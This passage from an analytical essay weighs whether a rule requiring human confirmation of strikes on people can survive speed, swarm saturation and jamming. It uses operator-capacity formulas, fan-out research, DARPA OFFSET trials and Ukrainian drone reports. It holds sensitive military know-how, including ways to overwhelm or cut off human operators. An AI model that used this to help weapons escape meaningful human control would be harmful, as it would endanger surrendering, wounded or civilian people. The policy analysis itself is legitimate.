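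This evidence is good but limited, because it comes from one manufacturer with few customers, who were mostly guarding fixed sites. A guard at an air base has good reason to worry about shooting a mechanic and little reason to expect an infantry assault. He also has a lot of time to decide. *Gizmodo* reported in 2012 that a South Korean turret could kill a man at night from three kilometres away. A man jogging towards it at three metres per second would take almost 17 minutes to cover that distance. A platoon in a trench 200 metres from the enemy might have asked DODAAM for something different.

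Speed may not have been the main reason militaries wanted such weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Case Against Killer Robots* (2012) counted some existing anti-personnel weapons as precursors of fully autonomous ones, and said they appealed to militaries partly because they need fewer people. A sentry gun with an operator can still provide most of that benefit, because one guard can watch over several guns as long as they don't all find a target at once.

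### Armed robots on the ground

DODAAM also sells a version of its turret on an uncrewed ground vehicle, called the Athena. Israel put an armed uncrewed vehicle, the Guardium, on patrol along the Gaza border. Scharre reports that, according to the Israelis, the vehicle may drive itself but a person controls the gun. Russia built the Uran-9, a small robotic tank with a heavy machine gun and rockets, and has spoken of future robotic units that could operate independently.

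The war in Ukraine has been the largest test of uncrewed weapons so far, and operators have stayed closely involved. In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre estimated that tens of thousands of drones were in use on the front lines, mostly controlled remotely by people. A confirmation rule would add no delay for an armed ground robot controlled in the same way, because the operator who aims the gun through its camera also decides whether to fire. The rule adds delay only when software searches for targets and aims the weapon.

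Robots may take longer to work without a person watching on the ground than in the air. Scharre told the Carnegie Council audience that building a vehicle that can navigate on the ground is really hard, and that even recognising a pothole is a challenge for computer vision. Self-driving cars rely on very detailed maps, which an army often won't have. As long as robots need help with ditches and craters, someone will probably be watching the screen when an enemy soldier appears.

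A soldier who hesitates in a doorway may die, but if a robot is wrecked because it waited, its owner can buy another. This weakens the self-defence argument for letting robots shoot people without approval, except when the robot is covering soldiers who will be hit if it doesn't shoot first.

### The few strikes that matter most

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object that the rare cases are the decisive ones. Suppose confirmation makes no difference to 98 strikes out of 100 but prevents two that would have killed a machine-gunner pinning down a whole company and an engineer about to breach the defences. The average effect would be small, but losing those two strikes could decide the battle.

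The enemy can also have some effect on how rare these cases are. Soldiers already keep their rushes short because they know roughly how long a gunner needs to aim. If they learn that the other side needs ten seconds to approve a shot, they will try to stay exposed for less time than that. An argument based on how people move today could therefore weaken once one side requires confirmation.

Attackers who advance in short rushes are still exposed to fire. A soldier who covers 20 metres in a four-second rush needs 15 rushes to cross 300 metres. If the operator can approve the strike during his first pause, the gun can fire at him during the other 14 rushes without further approval. Attackers can avoid this by breaking the software's track, for example with smoke, or by sending more people than the operators can check. Both are serious problems for a confirmation rule, but they are separate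 from the original claim that people move too fast for an operator to confirm a strike.

Scharre expects the pressure to grow. He told 80,000 Hours that over several decades the narrow area in which machines now fight at their own speed could spread along an entire front, with thousands of drones on each side, and that humans "can't possibly be in the loop" of such a battle. He also expects strong competitive pressure to remove people from the loop in at least some situations. This is in tension with his earlier argument but compatible with it, because most targets on a front full of drones would be drones and missiles, which a rule about strikes on people would still let a defender shoot down automatically. The conflict arises when soldiers are also at the front and one side's machines attack them without waiting for an operator.

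### An exception for a position being overrun

A possible remedy is an emergency exception. The guns would normally wait for an operator, but a commander could let them fire without confirmation if the position was about to be overrun.

Scharre explains in the Carnegie Council talk that naval crews don't sail in peacetime with their defensive guns in fully automatic mode, but can switch to it in wartime. According to SIPRI, the US Navy reserves full automation on Aegis for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, and a commander decides when to activate an air defence system and can stop it at any time. Such modes have existed since at least the 1980s, and Scharre says that militaries haven't used them widely in conflicts. This is encouraging because it shows that a military can have an automatic mode for decades without leaving it on.

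The comparison is weaker for guns that shoot people. The Phalanx gun on a warship checks whether an object is approaching, how fast it is moving and whether it is on course to hit the ship. Very few harmless things approach a ship at the speed of a missile. A person coming towards a trench may be attacking, but he may also be surrendering, wounded or a friendly soldier on his way back. Distance, direction and speed cannot distinguish these cases, so the exception would remove human confirmation where mistakes are easy to make.

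Human supervision would not help much either. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre compares supervised weapons to cars with an autopilot, whose drivers have failed to notice trouble and take over in time at 70 miles per hour. A commander whose position is collapsing will be at least as busy as those drivers. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision of it is too limited to have any real effect. By that standard, the exception allows full autonomy for a few minutes, and states should probably describe it that way.

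Switching the guns to emergency mode also requires a human decision. If attackers break cover 50 metres away and run at five metres per second, they arrive in ten seconds, so the commander has no more time to authorise the mode than an operator would have to approve a group of targets. The exception can help only when defenders see the attack coming, and then operators can usually confirm the first strikes. It is mainly useful later, when there are too many attackers to check or the operators are dead or wounded. It therefore does little to answer the objection about speed, but more to answer the objection about numbers.

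The main danger is that armies start using the emergency mode routinely. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Scharre cites landmines as a precedent. The law allowed armies to use them if they marked and recorded the minefields, but in practice many didn't, and some scattered mines from the air. He thinks it is reasonable to fear that autonomous weapons would likewise go from a few acceptable uses to careless use everywhere. Metis expects the area in which people hand control to machines to expand slowly.

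A vague exception would make it likely that commanders leave the gun firing without confirmation. If the rule says only "when a position is in danger", a commander near the front could honestly claim that his position is always in danger. He also has little reason to switch back to requiring confirmation, since he may lose soldiers if he does so too early and will probably never learn if the gun killed someone who was trying to surrender.

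A stricter version would limit the emergency mode to fixed guns and a marked strip of ground directly in front of the position. Drones would not have the mode, because a drone can fly off and look for people who threaten nobody, whereas a fixed gun can hit only people who come within its range. The commander would need a physical key to activate the mode, and the guns would record every activation, with camera footage, for someone outside the unit to review. If the attackers turned back and left the strip, the guns would have to stop firing at them.

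The mode should also expire automatically. If it lasted ten minutes, a commander who wanted to keep it on all day would have to turn the key 144 times, leaving a log entry each time. A government that had decided to ignore the rule could still change the software, and Article 36 and others who want to ban autonomous weapons that target people would reject even this version. But a timer addresses the weakness Scharre describes in the landmine rules, which required extra work from soldiers who wanted to obey them. With a timer, the extra work falls on the commander who wants to keep the exception going.

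## Swarms and saturation attacks: more targets than operators

Critics who say that human confirmation fails against large numbers of targets may be thinking of a ship or base defending itself against hundreds of missiles and drones, or of an army sending its own swarm against enemy soldiers. Both can involve more targets than the operators can check. But shooting down missiles and drones is not a strike on people, so a rule requiring confirmation of strikes on people would affect only the swarm attack on soldiers.

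Loose use of the word "swarm" makes swarms and saturation attacks easier to confuse. Artem Veselov writes in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) that it is one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, and that people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. Drones can saturate a defence without coordinating with one another.

### Automatic guns on ships and bases

The usual example of automatic defence is the Phalanx gun on warships. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, explains in Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that an operator can switch the gun to automatic fire if too many missiles are about to hit the ship. He says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. In 2017 SIPRI found that most such weapons were defensive and were meant for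 situations in which humans had too little time to respond.

An operator who must approve fire at each missile may run out of time when several arrive together. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a ship's radar detects four missiles six kilometres away, all flying at 300 metres per second, and the ship's gun can hit them only in the last 1.5 kilometres. They come within its reach after 15 seconds and strike the ship after 20. If the operator needs ten seconds per missile, he approves the first in time but finishes checking the second just as it hits, so the gun destroys only one. With automatic fire, the limit is how fast the gun can engage targets. If it needs two seconds per missile, it destroys two, twice as many as with operator approval, but the ship would need more guns to stop all four.

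This is a good argument against requiring confirmation for every kind of target, but not against requiring it for strikes on people. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times, reports that Iran sent thousands of large drones against cities, airfields and oil facilities in the Middle East in early 2026. Under a rule that requires confirmation only for strikes on people, a defender could have let its guns fire at all of them automatically. Directive 3000.09's allowance for automatic defence against saturation attacks also concerns materiel.

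### An assault with drones, vehicles and soldiers

Machines and people increasingly attack together, which makes the reply harder to apply. The Kyiv Independent's *'A new model of warfare'* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced drone assault units that combine aerial drones, ground drones and infantry in a single system. The ministry said these units had retaken a large amount of territory in the south since February.

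Suppose 60 aerial drones, ten ground robots, four armoured vehicles and 30 soldiers on foot attack a trench. The defenders' guns may fire without confirmation at 74 of these 104 targets, including the crewed vehicles, which count as materiel. Four operators who need ten seconds per target can check the 30 soldiers in 80 seconds, but they would need 260 seconds to check all 104 targets. Limiting the rule to people therefore helps the defenders a good deal, and it will help them more as robots replace soldiers in assaults.

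But the guns need software that can tell a ground robot from a crawling soldier, perhaps through smoke. A warship's crew can switch the whole gun to automatic, but a gun in a trench would need separate settings for machines and people. If the software can't classify a target, the safe default is to treat it as a person. If it can't classify 20 of the 74 machines, the operators need 130 seconds to make 50 checks.

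Armoured vehicles cause a more serious problem when they unload. Suppose one stops 100 metres from the trench and eight soldiers get out and jog forward at three metres per second. They arrive in 33 seconds, and four operators can check all eight in 20 seconds. If all four vehicles unload at once, the operators can check only 12 of the 32 soldiers before the first ones reach the trench. The defenders' best protection against this is to fire at the vehicles automatically throughout their approach. If the vehicles still get through, the scope reply no longer helps, and the defenders need either more operators or a faster way to confirm.

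### How many strikes a team can confirm

The same problem arises for an army that sends a swarm against people. Suppose *k* operators each need *c* seconds per confirmation, and the engagement window is *W* seconds. One operator can make at most *W*/*c* confirmations in that time, so the whole team can confirm at most

*kW*/*c*

targets. Four operators who need ten seconds each can confirm 24 people in a minute. Against the mass assaults discussed earlier, they could check 132 attackers who jog across a kilometre of open ground, but only 24 who cross it on motorcycles.

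This is an upper limit because it assumes that the software shows each operator a new picture immediately, that no two operators check the same person, and that the drones are already close to their targets. If each drone needs another 20 seconds to reach its target and can't start its approach until someone approves the strike, operators have only 40 seconds of the minute for checks, and the limit falls to 16.

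Operators also can't work at full capacity for long. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A crew could probably exceed that limit for a minute, but not for a whole afternoon. Applying the limit would reduce the 24 confirmations to about 17.

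However, a team doesn't have to check every enemy soldier in view. Most small attack drones destroy themselves when they strike, so a swarm of 12 can carry out at most 12 strikes, whether it finds 12 people or 200. If the operators decline one target in four, they need 16 checks to use up all 12 drones, which takes four operators 40 seconds. A machine gun or a bomber with a large supply of ammunition has no such limit, so the number of people in view matters more.

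By the same formula, a force needs *Nc*/*W* operators for *N* strikes. A hundred strikes within one minute would require 17 operators, and the same number spread over ten minutes would require two. A hundred drones flown by hand at the same time would need at least a hundred pilots. The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain. A confirmation rule would therefore leave an army with much, but not all, of the labour that a swarm is supposed to save.

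### Confirming five people at once

Group confirmation raises the limit. Suppose each approval covers five people whom the operator can see together, such as a squad crossing a field. The table gives the largest number of people against whom four operators could approve strikes.

| Window | One person at a time, 10 s each | Groups of five, 10 s per group | Groups of five, 20 s per group |
|---|---|---|---|
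| 20 seconds | 8 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 minute | 24 | 120 | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 120 | 600 | 300 |

If the operator spends ten seconds on the group, the average time per person falls from ten seconds to two, or to four if he spends twenty. If he kept to ten seconds per person, each group would take 50 seconds and the team could approve only 20 people in a minute, fewer than if it had checked them one at a time.

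Some of this saving is reasonable, because an operator who has recognised a field, a direction of attack and a type of uniform doesn't have to work them out again for each soldier. But part of it comes from looking less closely at each man, as with the three at the treeline.

Grouping targets also makes each approval more likely to include a mistake. Suppose one in every 50 people the software proposes is someone the force must not attack, and these cases occur independently. A group of five then has almost a 10% chance of including at least one such person, and operators should expect two or three such groups among 24. An operator who notices the mistake should be able to remove that person and approve the other four strikes. If the screen only lets him accept or reject the whole group, he has to give up four lawful strikes to protect one person, and he may be unwilling to do that in the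 middle of an assault.

Group confirmation therefore suits a line of soldiers advancing together and firing, but not a crowded street, where people may have nothing in common except appearing in the same camera frame. A sensible rule could let operators approve larger groups in the first situation and require individual approval in the second, though commanders would have to decide quickly which situation they were in.

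### Fan-out and its weaknesses

Researchers who study robots use a different measure of how much one person can handle. *Fan-out* is the number of robots that one operator can control effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a way to measure how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. The standard formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

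Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again. Suppose a drone can search for 90 seconds on its own and then needs 10 seconds of help. While it searches, the operator can help nine others, so the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 90/10 + 1 = 10.

In practice the formula often gives too high a number. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots that searched for targets among obstacles. They first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it reached the goal or got stuck. Comparison with recordings of people at work showed that these times were too long. Users redirected robots early when they saw trouble coming, and often gave them shorter tasks because they didn't trust them with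 longer ones. Olsen and Wood then measured how long a robot makes progress between commands instead, which matched the results better.

They also argued that interaction time should grow with the number of robots. An operator has to notice which robot needs help, remember what it was doing, solve its problem and give a command. The first two steps take longer with 20 robots than with two. If interaction time in the example above doubled to 20 seconds, the fan-out would fall from 10 to 5.5.

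Cummings and Mitchell added the time that robots spend waiting, either because the operator is busy with another robot or because he hasn't noticed that they need him. In their simulation, one person supervised four aircraft that flew planned routes to attack air defences. He had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, and sometimes had to arm and fire the weapons by hand. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost track of what was going on. Even in a highly automated version, in which the operator was supposed to step in only when necessary, the prediction fell by 36%.

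That last result matters for critics who want to replace confirmation with a veto. With a veto, strikes no longer wait for approval, but the supervisor still has to notice a bad target in time to stop the strike.

Another flaw of fan-out for strikes on people is that the formula assumes robots need attention at different times, so one operator can handle them in turn. A swarm that flies over an infantry company may find ten people at the same moment. An operator with a fan-out of ten and ten-second checks would take 100 seconds to check them all, and several would probably have taken cover by then. During a quiet search, the same operator might manage far more than ten drones, since a drone that has found nobody has nothing to confirm. The *kW*/*c* limit is more useful for judging a confirmation rule because it directly addresses the moment when the most targets appear at once.

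### One commander and a hundred robots

Fan-out also counts each robot as a separate job, but one command to a swarm can move dozens of vehicles. The largest published tests of such commands come from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which held six field exercises at army training towns for its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET). *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) reports that the programme aimed to launch 250 aerial and ground vehicles from a launch zone of limited size, and that the vehicles often blocked each other.

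The roboticist Julie Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research, people's workload rose with the number of ground robots, which often made overall performance worse. Adams worked on one of the OFFSET teams. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answered the title's question with "Yes!"

Their study took place during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A swarm commander, who could not see the real vehicles, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed their positions on a model of the town. The commander started prepared mission plans and then gave further orders, called tactics, such as surveying a building or returning to the launch area. The software usually chose which vehicles would carry out an order, and the vehicles worked out their own routes. On the main days, the team fielded between 81 and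 93 real vehicles, along with simulated ones.

The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. They collected 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts and classified 377 of them, about 3%, as overload. Four of the shifts used only simulated vehicles because of rain. The longest continuous overload lasted a little over four minutes, during a shift in which the communications network kept failing.

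These results are impressive, but they provide little evidence about confirming strikes. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours every week, so ordinary soldiers might have found the work harder. The targets were printed tags that stood for enemies, civilians, bombs and other objects. The vehicles' cameras could read them easily, and nobody had to look at a picture of a person and decide whether he was surrendering. Confirming a strike is mostly looking at pictures, but the researchers had to estimate visual workload from an older model because the headset couldn't track the commander's eyes.

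Live video was not much help either. Earlier exercises had shown that the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. The vehicles could send no live pictures from inside buildings. Adams and colleagues expected even a few video feeds to increase the commander's workload. A commander may therefore be unable to watch video from ten vehicles, even when able to direct a hundred on a map.

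On the busiest day, one commander issued 14 tactics in about two minutes, which the researchers called "a very high number". That is one every eight or nine seconds, close to the pace of the ten-second checks used here. The comparison is rough because composing an order takes more steps than accepting or declining a proposed strike, and because a mistake about a strike can kill someone. Still, it suggests that one person should not be expected to direct a swarm and confirm its strikes at the same time.

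One commander found the part of the trial most like confirmation the hardest. He had to pick out simulated drones one by one from a launch area that also held real ones, and he knew that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. He said he felt "red lined" when he had to keep choosing vehicles by hand. The task was easy to get wrong and left him no attention for anything else.

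A force could divide the work, with one person directing the swarm and several others approving its strikes. In the last shift, the two commanders tried sharing a swarm of 140 real vehicles by splitting the area between them. One said this reduced his workload. The other said the extra talking increased his, and that he couldn't always tell which of them had caused something near the boundary. Under the capacity formula, a second operator doubles the number of confirmations, but in practice the gain will be somewhat smaller unless the software makes clear who is responsible for each target.

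The other main OFFSET system let the operator order a particular attack. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes its "secure artifact" command, which the operator could use to manually send the swarm to neutralise a threat. The operator gestured on the map, and the software selected the nearest object. That was good enough for tags on a training ground, but if three people were standing close together, the system would have to show which of them it had selected before anyone approved the strike.

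### What swarms do in Ukraine

Ukrainian units have begun to use small drone swarms against Russian troops, and in the best-described systems the operator still chooses the targets. Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, makes one called Pasika. According to The Straits Times, its drones fly to a chosen area by themselves and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they are told to strike targets the operator has identified.

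This arrangement deals with much of the timing problem because the drones are already overhead, so operators can use nearly the whole engagement window for confirmation instead of losing part of it to flight. A Ukrainian National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud said Pasika had been very effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones to stop. Critics expect confirmation to fail against such assaults. Samosud's account is encouraging, but he gave no figures and did not say whether the operator picks out each man or approves a whole cluster.

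The Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly had its first combat success in September 2025, when a single operator used a scout drone to find a target and two bomber drones then attacked it automatically. This fits a confirmation rule as long as the operator chose the particular people. If he chose only a treeline and the bombers looked for people inside it, he would have authorised the strikes in advance rather than confirmed them. Swarmer says it has since tested up to 25 drones together. Even if all 25 found a person in the same minute, five operators taking ten seconds per check could confirm every strike.

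Auterion, an American company that has supplied tens of thousands of its drone kits to Ukraine, makes swarming software called Nemyx, which may already be in use there. The operator selects a target, and the drones divide up the work. If the enemy shoots one down, another takes over its target. This needs no second approval, because the operator has already chosen the person and only the weapon has changed.

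Russia's V2U drones coordinate more simply. Each drone's wing colour shows the others its place in the order of attack. If the first drone misses its target, the next one tries. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go before its turn and take the drones behind it along. A swarm can have a sophisticated way of dividing up targets and still require a person to approve them.

Drones that arrive one after another are easier for a single operator to handle. *Multi-drone control* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes how an assault battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, delivers cargo this way. The drones take off in turn and fly to the destination on their own. The operator switches between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission. The battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

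An attacking force could borrow the method and space its drones ten seconds apart, so that one operator could check each target as the drone reached it. Twelve drones would then take about two minutes to attack instead of striking together. The soldiers below would scatter after the first explosion, so the force would give up surprise to use fewer operators. Supply missions don't depend on surprise in this way, so the battalion's results can't show how much a strike unit would lose by spacing out its drones.

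The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, is working towards vast numbers of drones that fly and find targets by themselves. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that mature swarms of even tens of drones were two or three years away, mainly because it is hard to build radio networks that let so many drones share data. However, Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes on 13 March 2026 that used 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, and The Economist suggests that swarms may have played a role.

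If 400 drones attacked people over the course of an hour, two operators could confirm every strike and would be busy for more than half of it. If all 400 found their targets within one minute, the force would need 67 operators, and for a thousand drones it would need 167. That is far fewer than a thousand pilots, but a force that let the drones select their own targets could launch them with a handful of people. The 167 operators would also need a clear picture from every drone at the moment of decision, sent over the same crowded radio networks that already limit the size of a swarm.

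## Jamming: when the operator cannot be reached

The objections about speed and numbers both assume that an operator can confirm a strike if he has enough time. Jamming can make that impossible. A jammer transmits a powerful signal on the frequencies a drone uses and drowns out the operator's signal. A slower target or a second operator then doesn't help, because no confirmation can reach the drone.

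When jamming cuts off the supervisor, a drone that needs confirmation can't attack, while one that attacks unless vetoed becomes in effect fully autonomous. An enemy with enough jammers could therefore disarm a force that requires confirmation, without shooting down any of its drones. Horowitz told Schneider that some ability to finish an attack without an operator is "an absolute necessity" for militaries that fight under heavy jamming.

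### Why the link fails near the target

Many of the small attack drones used in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator flies by watching live video from an onboard camera. The operator can confirm a strike only if the video reaches him and his answer reaches the drone.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains why a drone is most likely to lose contact with its operator just before it strikes. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, based this 2025 paper on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Russian units place portable jammers with a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. Radio signals weaken with distance, so an approaching drone receives less of its operator's signal and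 more of the jammer's. The drone also descends, so hills or buildings may block the link. Larger jammers disrupt much wider areas, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones by accident.

Satellite links can also fail as a drone dives at its target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons from the war for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that steep dives sometimes break the Hornet drone's Starlink connection. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays his interview with Business Insider, reports that Ukrainian operators often lose the signal before impact.

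A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the last 200 to 300 metres in seven to ten seconds. The operator may have a good link for nearly the whole flight but lose it in those final seconds, which determine whether a hand-flown drone hits its target.

It is hard to say how many strikes jamming prevents. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50%. Bondar lists four causes of failure (jamming, pilot error, the physical limits of radio, and moving targets) but doesn't say how many failures each one causes. The gap between average and skilled pilots suggests that many failures have causes other than jamming, although skilled pilots may also be better at avoiding jamming.

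### What terminal guidance adds

Terminal guidance lets software fly the drone for the last seconds before impact. The pilot finds a target, marks it on the screen and hands over control. The drone then tracks the marked object and steers into it, even if the link fails.

CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews, not from a trial. Bondar says people in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct, but some of those companies sell the software. The figures are also rather loose. They imply a gain of anywhere from three and a half times (20% to 70%) to eight times (10% to 80%), yet the paper sums it up as three to four times. A skilled pilot who already succeeds with 40% of his drones would not quite double his success rate.

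The evidence is best for large targets. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank or trench but perhaps not at the weakest point. VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, helps most against targets such as tanks and artillery. A person is much smaller and can lie down or step behind a tree. ZIR System, another Ukrainian maker, says its software also recognises infantry and is accurate to about 90 centimetres, but CSIS gives no separate hit rate for strikes on people.

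Ukraine found the gain convincing enough to buy more of these drones. In 2024 it ordered 10,000 with AI guidance, about 0.5% of its drones that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought that year to have AI guidance. If hit rates do rise from 15% to 75%, equipping half of a fleet would triple its hits.

### Confirming before the link fails

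Most of this gain is compatible with a confirmation rule. As CSIS explains the Ukrainian military's usage, last-mile guidance takes over once the drone is within sight of the target "and the operator has confirmed the target". The 70–80% figure that critics might cite against the rule therefore applies to a weapon that can comply with it.

Several newer systems work the same way. With The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, the operator chooses a target before the software locks on, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. The Bumblebee is a drone from a venture backed by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. After its pilot has pointed it at a target, it can lose contact with him and still hit the target through heavy jamming, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, which cites a New York Times investigation.

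The rule forbids a drone that loses its link from looking for a new person to attack. The phrase "last-mile autonomy" can hide whether a drone would do this. Horowitz describes weapons that may carry a library of targets they are allowed to hit. The rule lets a drone use that library to keep tracking the man its operator chose, but not to replace him with someone else who matches it, and drones of both kinds could look identical from the outside.

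Jamming forces the operator to decide earlier. If a jammer reaches 300 metres and the operator needs ten seconds to check the target, a drone flying at 30 metres per second must send its picture from at least 600 metres away. A drone that can hover may wait outside the jammer's reach while the operator looks, but this uses up its battery and gives soldiers time to notice it.

Deciding from farther away is harder when the target is a person. CSIS says recognition software on drones now works at an average of one kilometre in combat, but CSIS mostly discusses military equipment as targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" explains that detection quickly becomes less reliable when a target covers only a few pixels. A tank seen from the side fills roughly twenty times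 as much of the picture as a standing man. From 600 metres, an operator may recognise the tank easily but be unable to tell whether the man is carrying a rifle or one end of a stretcher. Better cameras would help, but Jack says high-quality sensors are expensive, and an FPV drone usually flies only once.

After the link fails, nobody can call the drone off. If the target raises his hands eight seconds before impact, the drone will hit him anyway. An artillery shell already in the air can't be called back either, so terminal guidance is no worse than many ordinary weapons in this respect. But the gap between approval and impact should be short. If the drone could strike twenty minutes after approval, the operator would have little basis for knowing what the target would be doing when he died. A rule could limit the gap to, say, thirty seconds.

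Software can also drift from one target to another. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 report from the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 loitering drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. If soldiers in the same uniform were walking in single file, a similar fault could make the drone switch from the man the operator approved to the man behind him. A drone that loses its lock on a person should therefore break off unless it can recognise him again. It would hit fewer targets under this rule, because men on foot often disappear behind trees and walls.

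### Hunting people beyond the link

The rule reduces military effectiveness more if the link fails before the operator has chosen a target. Suppose a force sends 100 drones against soldiers on foot. Once an operator has confirmed a target, the drone hits it 75% of the time, the middle of CSIS's range. Under the rule, a drone that loses its link earlier must abandon its attack. Without the rule, it searches alone and succeeds half as often, a figure invented for this example.

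| Drones cut off before confirmation | Hits with the rule | Hits without it | Share of hits lost to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 | 71 | 5% |
| 30 | 53 | 64 | 18% |
| 60 | 30 | 53 | 43% |
| 90 | 8 | 41 | 82% |

A force that faces only small jammers around individual positions is probably near the top of the table. It is lower if it faces long-range jamming or sends drones farther than its radios can reach.

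The loss from requiring confirmation also depends on how well the drones find targets on their own. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, human pilots regularly spotted targets that AI-assisted drones missed. If an unlinked drone succeeded only a tenth as often as one with a confirmed target, the loss in the last row would fall from 82% to 47%. That is still a large loss, but the force without the rule would hit only 14 people with 100 drones and might decide that hunting this way wasted drones.

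The military case for letting drones hunt without a link to an operator is probably strongest in the strip of land just behind the enemy's front line, which civilians have left and enemy infantry must cross on foot. Drones that searched this strip on their own could attack reinforcements however heavy the jamming. Their crews could launch them from farther back, which matters because Russia's Rubicon drone unit prioritizes killing Ukrainian drone operators. The force would also need fewer operators, which is one reason swarms attract armies.

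Even an area without civilians may contain wounded, surrendering or friendly soldiers, and the risk of hitting the wrong people grows with distance. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term, at least to guide the drone to the right area before it starts searching.

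Most targets worth a long flight behind the front are not people. Ukraine's long-range drones attack factories, airfields, aircraft and refineries, which a confirmation rule would not cover. Operators can also sometimes stay involved at long range. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has struck Russian oil refineries, described a target more than 1,250 kilometres away, and CSIS says the final approach was still mainly manual. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how the drone stays in contact.

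### Keeping the operator in contact

The most direct answer to jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it unreels as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable, so radio jammers don't affect them. The operator can watch the target until impact and call off the strike if the person targeted surrenders, which isn't possible when a drone has lost its radio link and is guiding itself to the target.

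Russia and Ukraine have both widely adopted fibre-optic drones. The Institute for the Study of War found that both had trouble developing machine-learning drones for the front in 2024 and early 2025, and scaled up production of fibre-optic drones instead. Their reasons were presumably practical, but the choice suggests that an army can resist jamming without giving up human confirmation.

A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable has to carry the spool, which leaves less capacity for its battery or warhead, and it can't fly farther than the cable reaches. The cable may catch on trees or buildings, and, as Horowitz points out, somebody may cut it. This makes it a poor choice for drones that have to go deep behind the front.

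A relay drone can pass signals between the operator and the attacking drone. This helps most when a hill blocks the link, because the relay can fly high enough to have a clear line to both. It helps less against a jammer beside the target, since the jammer will usually be closer to the attacking drone than the relay is. CSIS adds that relays aren't always available or reliable when conditions change quickly.

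Better radios can also keep operators connected to their drones. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine an older model, the X2, which used fixed frequencies and struggled so badly with Russian jamming that it damaged the company's reputation. Skydio's newer X10D can resist jamming. The V-BAT, made by the American company Shield AI, passed a test in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and sent back the position of a Russian air defence battery for a rocket strike. The X10D and V-BAT are reusable reconnaissance drones, so their owners can justify better radios than an army would put in a drone that destroys itself.

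If the link fails anyway, a drone may be able to fly through the jamming. VGI-9 has a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area, where the pilot can take over again and look for a target. This is compatible with a confirmation rule, but it doesn't help when the target is inside the jammed area.

A drone that never regains its link can fly home or disable itself. Either way, the force loses the strike. If the drone disables itself, the force also loses the drone, which may fall into enemy hands with its software intact. To get home without satellite navigation, the drone has to find its own way, which some Ukrainian systems can do by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. The larger problem is that an enemy who knows every jammed drone will abort its strike has a strong reason to jam everything.

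Another option is to let a drone that has lost its link look for equipment but not for people. Ukraine says it did something close to this in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when it used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases and hit 41 aircraft. Some of the drones lost their signal, continued along planned routes and armed their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. Limiting drones to equipment would still allow such strikes, as well as attacks on tanks, guns and radars, which are usually worth more to an army than a single soldier.

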